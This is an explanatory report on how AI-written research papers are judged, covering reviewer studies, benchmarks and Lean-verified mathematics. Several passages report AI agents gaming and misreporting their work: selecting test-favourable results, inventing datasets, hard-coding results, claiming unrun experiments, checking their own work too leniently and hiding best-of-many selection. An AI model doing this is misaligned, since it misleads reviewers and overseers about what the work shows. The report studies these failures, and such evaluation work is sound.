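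Graders who see only the manuscript also give credit for plausible ideas that haven't been tested. They can judge whether a method should work, and language models are good at proposing methods that sound plausible. This may explain some of Kimi Code's results. Its papers in areas that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when graders saw only the manuscripts, but 0.50 points lower when they also saw the artifacts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers in these well-established fields are easier for agents to imitate, but the experiments are harder to run correctly.

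A paper that admits its method failed looks honest, and AI reviewers gave credit for this both with and without the artifacts. Zhang and colleagues believe human reviewers would not. Candor about limitations may also have raised scores. One Codex paper, openly described as a pilot study with 12 test items, scored 6.30 from its manuscript, well above the average for accepted ICLR papers, though admitting that a sample is tiny doesn't make the evidence stronger. An honestly reported negative result may also be wrong if the method failed only because of a bug in the agent's code.

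### Is it worth checking the artifacts?

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that artifacts help. It tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on an invented pattern-recognition task that the models could not have seen in training. Both systems favored experiments that did well on the test data, even when the training or validation results were weak, which resembles p-hacking. They also sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in their papers.

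An AI auditor then looked for such problems. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. This comparison is much fairer than ResearchArena's because the auditor had the same task each time and only the evidence changed. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that AI systems conduct on their own.

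That would add a lot of work to a review system that is already short of people. In ResearchArena, two people had to inspect every paper. Rerunning experiments also takes computing time. With Claude Code, an average project took 13 hours, most of it spent on experiments. Some projects took more than 40 hours, even though the team kept the hardware modest. Graders also need access to the code and data. Luo and colleagues could examine systems whose code is public, but they list Zochi and Carl, both of which wrote accepted papers, as closed. Some data, such as patients' scans, may be impossible to share.

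Software can do part of this checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that reads an agent's code and then runs it to check the paper's claims, and *VeriLoop* traces reported numbers back to the original logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether AI helps people with these checks by having eight machine-learning researchers look for errors in an AI-written paper. Four had only the code and the paper, and four could also use AI audit agents. A trial this small could detect only a very large benefit.

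Automated checks also make mistakes, which can lead to false accusations against authors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. That figure was wrong because the program had extracted and classified the citations badly, and the corrected figure was about 0.14%.

Graders with full access can still miss a problem. One Claude Code paper on compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, claimed to use 87 test programs when its artifacts supported only 20. The three AI reviewers had been told to reject such papers, but they gave it an average of 5.33, so at least one scored it 6 or higher. The records can also be false. In Kimi Code's vision paper, the published results closely followed numbers written into the code, so comparing the paper with the saved results might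 have revealed nothing. A grader had to read the code to see that no model had produced the results.

Artifacts also do little to help graders judge whether a paper is new or important. Another Claude Code paper, on data cleaning, closely resembled an earlier study it didn't cite. It too averaged 5.33 when graded with artifacts. Only someone who knew or found the earlier study could have spotted the overlap.

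ResearchArena's main limitation is that nobody inspected the code and logs behind the 200 human papers. Human researchers also make coding errors and leave out failed experiments, so some of their papers would surely lose points under the same inspection. Readers can therefore use the mismatch rates of 5% to 77% to judge how far to trust each agent's papers, but not how much less trustworthy those papers are than human ones.

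## What do scientists find when AI works on their own unpublished questions?

A scientist who has spent months on a question can judge an agent's answer to it better than almost anyone else. If the scientist's work is still unpublished, the agent can't have memorized the answer or find it online. Two studies from 2026 tested agents on such questions. In the shadow evaluations, agents wrote papers on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the scientists who had written the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' versions. In *Into the Unknown*, scientists set out their requirements in advance, and none of 135 AI-written papers met all of them.

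### Two questions, six days

Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, stable patterns of behavior such as being formal or cautious. The agent had to find out whether it could measure and control these traits by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

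The other submission was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use some property specific to this type of model.

The scientists who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions using an agent program called OpenClaw. For each question it had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 of credit for AI models, a separate budget for graphics processors and, at first, five days. The testers intervened three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, add a sixth day, and ask Claude to rewrite drafts they could hardly follow.

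An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on a NeurIPS form.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had hand-picked the five main traits it studied. He also objected that it measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. A model trained on formal text will use formal words, so this measure could exaggerate how well the method worked. Viet Nguyen's main objection to the TabPFN paper was that its conclusion was "a huge leap". The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could help.

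The agents did the engineering well. Without help, they ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and used hundreds of hours of processor time. This surprised the testers' collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey question beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

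The personas agent also produced one minor finding that interested Africa. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the bad behavior did not spread.

### How promising starts became weak papers

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, responded uncreatively when an experiment went badly, and rarely abandoned a failing approach. They also managed time and money poorly and gradually stopped following instructions.

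These failures combined in the TabPFN run. The agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on data it artificially altered. It then decided to write a paper arguing that the kind of alarm the authors wanted was impossible. It never changed course, although more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline.

During that time, when four rented machines kept crashing, the AI traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn its conclusion, it rechecked the statistics and found an error. It also put its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". It declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. Given another day, it submitted the final version two hours early, with 59% of its AI credit unspent.

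The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped after five hours because the first method had given some positive results. It used just over a third of its credit over the whole project. Both agents exceeded the nine-page limit in their instructions, so NeurIPS would have desk-rejected their papers.

Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small amount of data and dropped it when the test failed. Small tests often miss real effects. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard 70% of its good ideas. Because the agents tested their boldest ideas first, they ended up with the least interesting ones. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting".

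The rules may have made this worse. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, so a negative result was an easy way to meet the requirement. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that a human researcher would have started over much earlier, while there was still time and money to try something else.

### What the agents did with AI reviews

The agents could get reviews of their drafts from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and from three outside AI reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and a paid service called refine.ink. The separate copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision.

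These reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts made later. The AI review of the TabPFN paper included Nguyen's main point, that failing with "six hand-designed statistics" did not prove that nothing would work. The review of the personas paper described the chosen traits as the "friendliest possible case" for the method.

The agents mostly responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The personas agent did run some stronger experiments requested in its first AI review, but neither agent rethought its basic choice of data and methods. This was partly because the reviews listed serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also gave too much weight to favorable reviews. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although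 the other reviewers were far more negative. In the ResearchArena test, the Stanford reviewer scored accepted and rejected human papers almost the same.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could train agents to write papers that an AI reviewer rates highly, and the agents might improve quickly. But two bad papers can't establish that models are better at judging, as the team acknowledges, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The AI reviews were also too mild, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts scored 1 and 2 out of 6. This may have led the agents to conclude that a few more revisions would be enough.

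### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenClaw, rather than the model, may have caused the problems. The bug forced OpenClaw to restart 14 times during the TabPFN run and five times during the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. To check, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, with the same time and budget.

This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. Its experiments were again too small, its contribution was not new, and some of its figures were badly formatted. However, it found and used a real dataset that had shifted over time or between settings, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It also wrote down its hypotheses in advance and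 honestly reported a negative result.

The repeat makes it less likely that a faulty program caused the failures. But it covered only one of the two questions, and the original authors' published reviews cover only the Opus papers. The team had also spent much less time adapting Codex to the task. A reader commented on an essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), that planning, budgeting and deciding when work is good enough depend on the agent program as well as the model. A better program could therefore improve the results without changing the model.

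### Were the graders fair?

Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Both also co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but consider both papers unambiguously poor. They released the reviews and invited other experts to judge the papers, although they held back the TabPFN paper and its detailed logs because the original study was not yet public.

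The reviews contain some signs of bias. In a side comment that he would have left out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". He also questioned the point of working with a model's weights, since the agent had found this no better than steering the model's internal activity. But the authors had told the agent in their question to work with weights and had described the alternative as flawed, so the agent did not choose that premise. A blind reviewer might well have made the same criticism.

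Other comments suggest that the reviewers tried to be fair. Africa gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality. Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper's honesty and confirmed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. He rejected the paper for concluding too much from these results. That objection requires only basic logic, and an AI reviewer with no competing paper also made it.

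Bias probably didn't turn good papers into rejections, though it may have lowered some of their scores by a point. The small sample is a bigger problem. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, so two rejections can't show how often such agents succeed. Also, no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had months, and they might also have rejected a paper that a good doctoral student wrote in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number.

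The team's views may also have affected the study. Several of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a forecast that depends on AI doing AI research. They recruited collaborators with other views and asked 12 of them for predictions in advance. The median prediction was a 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept. Kapoor and Narayanan want future core teams to include people who disagree with them.

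### Writing the requirements first

*Into the Unknown* had ten scientists state their requirements before any agent began, whereas Africa and Nguyen decided what was wrong with the papers after reading them. Nearly all the scientists were current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, 15 in all, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the full list of requirements. It had to submit a new paper with its code and logs.

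Nobody had done these follow-ups, so there was no known correct answer to compare a submission with. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, but most research has no equivalent. The team instead checked necessary conditions, things that any successful paper on the question would have to do.

One problem is to find a better way to choose the next measurement in an experiment, so that scientists need fewer measurements overall. The requirements define full success as matching the final accuracy of two existing methods with at most half as many measurements, on at least four of five test cases. A grader can check this without knowing what the best method is, or even whether one exists. A new method that needs 60% as many measurements falls short, however well the paper is written. But a paper could meet every condition and still be dull or badly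 argued.

About half of the problems have no single number to improve. In one, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless, and must work out for itself which experiments would show this.

The conditions form three gates. The integrity gate checks, for example, whether the numbers in the paper match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The completeness gate checks whether the agent has submitted everything the task required. The sufficiency gate checks whether the results meet the scientist's standard. For each gate k, an AI judge works out

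p_k = conditions passed / conditions in that gate.

A paper passes a gate only if p_k = 1, and it is valid only if it passes all three gates. The team also reports a looser version that requires p_k to be at least 0.9.

### No valid papers

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. They had no time limit and could use the internet, and a program restarted them up to five times so they could check and improve their work. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times. The table gives the results, and its third column combines the scientific and completeness conditions.

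| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing the integrity gate (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of the sufficiency conditions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
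| Kimi K3 | 57% | 53% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 44% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity gate. The judge found that 90 papers didn't match their code, 85 had numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and none passed the sufficiency gate.

The percentages in the table are a better guide to what the agents can do than the number of valid papers, which was zero. To be valid, a paper had to meet every one of its conditions, and there were about 79 on average. An agent that met each of 79 conditions 97% of the time would meet them all only about 9% of the time, if its failures were independent. A condition counted as passed only if the judge gave it the highest available rating, so a modest success could count as a failure. Some conditions were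 about paperwork, such as a time-stamped plan, and 128 papers had missing or inadequate files or records. The judge recorded a missed scientific target in 83 papers, but not in the other 52.

The team also read the logs of 64 runs to find out why the agents fell short. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion checker from the same incomplete list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs finished. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations.

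More time did not seem to help here either. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest typical run, at 19.5 hours, and did worse than most of the other agents. Among runs by the same agent, the longer ones were no better.

All 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity gate in one study, but in the other, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results. The findings probably differ because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception in support of a more attractive conclusion, whereas a careless misstatement is enough to fail the integrity gate. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers. They found five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent had caught all five.

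### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* examines these integrity failures more closely and reports that the AI judge had hardly ever recorded outright cheating. Only about 1% of the relevant checks found results typed directly into the code, but in 52% of the checks comparing the paper with the code, the two didn't match. Typically, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

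The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 158 came from the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and the last six had no source. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place. For example, one paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy) of 0.9992 for the agent's own method. In the files, that value belonged to the baseline method that the agent was supposed to compare its own with.

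This mistake matters as much to a reader as an invented number would, but developers could prevent it in a different way, by having agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

However, the study's control test weakens the claim that most of these numbers were real. The researchers changed the last digits of genuine values to produce numbers that were certainly wrong, and 88% of those also matched something in the agent's files, because the files contain so many numbers. An invented number would therefore often look like a misplaced one. In one paper, the agent reported that its method multiplied the count of a certain quantum operation by 1.57, but the matching entry was a log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. The fidelity example is more convincing because both values measure the same thing. Readers can't tell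 from the labels how many of the 47 cases resemble each example.

### How far to trust the rubric

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so it may have favored its own papers. To test the judge, *Into the Unknown* gave the original papers' authors three AI-written follow-ups each, without revealing which agent had written which, and compared their criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 of the authors' points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The rubric covered 94% of the major weaknesses the authors listed, and the judge agreed with 83% of those it covered. For points about overall quality and impact, the rubric covered 75%, and the judge agreed with 64% of those.

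The judge therefore seems good at catching the faults it is supposed to catch. But this test started from the experts' criticisms, so it is weaker evidence about whether the judge also reports faults that aren't there. The test also shows that the necessary conditions don't cover some faults. One expert complained that the papers did not tell a story, and another that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had rated that paper's discussion of earlier work as substantive.

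*Beyond fabrication* checked for favoritism by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. Claude also found the fewest problems in the work of OpenAI's agents, so favoritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to explain their lead. But Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed only six. A more lenient judge than GPT-6 Astra would therefore have reported fewer than 114 failures, but it might also have missed real problems, since nobody has worked out which judge was right when they disagreed.

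Even a perfect judge would apply only one scientist's requirements. Claude Opus 5 drafted each rubric from the scientist's short description, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions. Some edits made the task stricter or more specific, and others gave the agents more freedom. For example, one draft required the motivation for a new method to come from a narrow area of the literature, and the scientist widened this to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics in general. An agent that found a better question and pursued it would probably fail, although a human researcher might win praise for doing the same.

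The team answers that the task descriptions disclosed every condition and marked which choices were open. It concedes that changing the scope can be reasonable in research, but it wanted to know whether an agent can carry out the direction a scientist gave it. The benchmark fairly tests that narrower ability. It doesn't test whether agents can find good questions, and the shadow evaluations are only slightly better for that, because scientists chose those questions too.

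### Do newer models do better?

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models have since overtaken those models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They noted, however, that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research.

The best comparison of old and new models so far comes from *Into the Unknown*, which tested them on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the completeness and sufficiency conditions, and Opus 5.5 met 80%. The number of papers that passed the integrity gate rose from zero with Opus 4.8 to four with Opus 5.5, and from six with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 with GPT-6 Astra. Scientific success improved less for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol met at least 90% of the sufficiency conditions in three papers, and GPT-6 Astra in four.

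In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found a similar mix of competence and weakness when it tested models on its own work, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It held the models to the same standards as its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A second test from the group was closer to a shadow evaluation, although it scored results on a fixed metric instead of asking the original authors. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to match the gains from a recent training technique that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. According to *Beyond fabrication*, which summarizes the full report, the agents also ran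 many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset, often without clearly disclosing this. After the evaluators corrected for this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

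## How are papers judged when a computer can check the proofs?

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check whether a paper's claims are true, which is the part of reviewing that graders of AI-written papers find hardest. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, some with Lean proofs, and in November a Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem the paper describes, whether it is new and whether it matters.

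### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains a precise statement of a theorem and its proof, which often uses definitions and earlier results from a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. The kernel accepts only a few basic axioms without proof, so the check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

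The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone leaves out the word "positive" when translating this into Lean. Then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 satisfy the equation, and an AI system could "disprove" the theorem in one line. Lean would accept the disproof because the mistranslated statement is false.

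On November 12, 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about AI-made Lean proofs, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report. Is the statement right? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Is the proof valid? Software can do nearly all the work of answering the last three, but answering the first requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

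### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It says that

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2,

where Re(s) is the real part of the complex number s. The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read.

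The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. The statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

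Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it from itself. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so no definition in them had been quietly altered. One independent kernel checked the full proof in about 28 minutes. He ran these checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but the other people who checked the proof reached the same verdict.

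The release also proves a version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge's release supplied these statements itself, so readers had to examine them more carefully. In two of them, a single "less than" sign excludes zeros with real part 0. With "less than or equal to", those statements would be false, so nobody could have proved them. Excluding too many zeros would be a more dangerous mistake, because the statement would be true but weaker than the real hypothesis, and Lean would still accept its proof.

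AI-assisted work has therefore already reached the highest level in mathematics, and establishing this didn't require a journal's decision. The kernel confirmed that the proof was correct, mathematicians had agreed for generations that the problem mattered, and everyone knew it was unsolved. But nobody had yet understood the proof, as KIberblick noted two days after the release.

### How OpenAI chose and checked its 722 manuscripts

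Most results don't come with this much agreement about their importance. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering number theory, topology, mathematical physics and many other areas. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that the company provided Lean versions of many of the proofs. It doesn't rate the manuscripts by importance or by the journals that might take them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt to one agent.

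The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, each about one open problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

A valid proof stays valid however many failed attempts came before it, so a model's low success rate is evidence about its ability but not about whether its finished proofs are right. In an experiment, by contrast, discarded attempts are a reason to doubt the one that worked.

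About 42% of the manuscripts (300 of 719) had a Lean proof of their main result, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The count excludes three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error. The company had been stricter with a smaller release in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped formalize the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

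Translating a proof into Lean can be far more work than writing it for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page AI-written proof that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had formalized. Without a Lean version, experts have to read the argument, and their verdicts are less exact. In June 2026, for example, experts graded four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems from the First Proof project. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system got "six or seven" basically right.

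Within four days of OpenAI's release, authors had repaired 14 proofs, in addition to the three they withdrew. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. How hard this is to confirm depends on the problem. One of the most important results has a formal statement of only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of ζ, so there is little room for error. A statement that relies on dozens of newly written definitions takes much longer to check.

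### What mathematicians thought of them

That nine-line result, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", is that ζ has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honors in mathematics (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, The Straits Times, 2026). Alpöge's proof in November established much more, since it shows that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2.

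Leech and colleagues assessed the leading results separately for significance, originality, usefulness to later research and practical value. A single overall grade would hide how differently a result can rate on each. For example, they called the quasi-Riemann result unprecedented in significance but gave it little credit for originality, because the paper describes it as mainly making two existing methods work together. They also saw no practical use for it.

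They also came closest to rating the whole collection. They counted 90 results that concern problems on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. AI models compiled that list, and it ranks problems rather than papers, so a manuscript that solves only a special case of a famous problem would get the same credit as one that solves it completely. No group of graders scored the same manuscripts, so there is no measure of how far graders would agree.

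The blog Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments from mathematicians in the first few days. Xiaolei Wu found that the list of problems included almost all the major open ones in his field, group theory. Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called those solutions deeply creative. These are first impressions from people who chose to write in, but they are specialists who know the problems well.

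Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, was much more critical. After a quick look, he thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality, and he expected that checking and understanding them would take months. He complained that OpenAI had not submitted its results to journals, explained how it selected the problems, or shared its failure rates. The figure of 4,000 attempted problems does, however, give a rough overall failure rate.

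A Lean proof doesn't make a paper readable. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The result has a Lean proof, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's complaint that the manuscript is "so horribly written" that nobody could get through it without an AI model's help. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, also found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing. In *MLR-Bench*, by contrast, AI-written machine learning papers scored well on clarity but poorly on soundness.

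Poor writing matters because mathematicians want to know that a theorem is true and also to reuse the ideas in its proof. Aaronson expects the ideas in these papers to lead to new results, some of them practical, once people understand them. OpenAI has promised better citations and explanations in future releases, and money for workshops on the major results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs such tests to develop tools for science.

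### Scales of importance

Epoch AI built a scale for rating mathematical problems by importance before anyone solves them. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems that mathematicians proposed and a three-person editorial board reviewed. Each problem belongs to one of four tiers.

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but it is not a priority for any large research program |
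| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy to solve problems like this regularly, though few people outside the subfield would pay much attention |
| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be one of the best results of the year |

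The top three tiers describe how other mathematicians would behave, which makes them easier to apply than a word like "significant". To assign a journal tier to a finished empirical paper, an Unjournal evaluator predicts which journal will accept it. Epoch's board instead estimates how many mathematicians would care about an answer, without predicting an editor's decision.

The tiers still depend on taste. Thomas Bloom, a member of the board, says that mathematical tastes differ widely, even among the three of them. When more than one tier seemed plausible, the board chose the lower one. The scale rates the problem, not the solution, so an AI system could earn a high tier by finding a simple trick that everyone had overlooked. Epoch promises to say so when this happens. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first AI solution, which was to a problem in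 the lowest tier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, eight months later, clearly meets the definition of a Breakthrough.

Epoch writes a separate program to check the answer to each of these problems instead of using Lean, so it can include only problems whose answers a program can test. For example, a program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. The set therefore leaves out many important questions in mathematics, and an AI system's record on it may not reflect its ability on other problems.

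Other scales from 2026 can look similar but measure different things. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how a wiki classifies AI work on the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The wiki records whether people made a significant contribution and whether similar results were already in the literature. A "standalone" AI result has little human help and no known precedent, so it is probably new but not necessarily important. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels of autonomy, from ordinary calculation upwards, and states that they do not measure scientific merit. A system at one of the higher levels could run a whole research program without discovering anything of interest.

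### Why experiments are different

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In mathematics, those assumptions are axioms and definitions that everyone can inspect, but in an empirical paper they include facts about the world. Lean could certify that a formula gives an unbiased estimate of a drug's effect if doctors assigned the drug at random, but not that doctors actually assigned it that way. If a doctor gave the drug to healthier patients instead, the paper would be wrong even though the theorem was true.

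Programs can check some parts of empirical work. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that a computer can rerun a calculation if the researchers have kept the code and its environment. But an expert has to judge whether an approximation suits the physical system, or whether a paper has overlooked earlier work.

PaperBenchX, for example, tests whether AI agents can repeat experiments from published papers using scientific software. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) describes one task, which was to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. GPT-6 Astra ran two simulations. Both converged, meaning the software settled on a stable answer, and some of the results met the requirements. However, the agent had written a key dimension into a settings file and never applied it to the simulated antenna, so the software had correctly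 analyzed the wrong design.

Of the experiments in 93 such tasks across 12 fields, 70 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents. On average, agents earned more than 60% of the marks for building the models and for running them, but only about 43% for results that supported the paper's conclusion. Experts spent over 1,000 hours preparing the tasks and grading rules, even with published answers to work from. A grader of new research has no such answer and can at best check necessary conditions, as *Into the Unknown* did.

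A program also cannot decide whether an experiment was worth doing. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, some more than a century old, and when an AI system solves one, they have already judged that problem important. An agent that chooses its own question in economics or medical imaging usually has no such list, so someone has to read the paper and decide whether the answer matters.

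## Does a journal's rank measure the quality of a paper?

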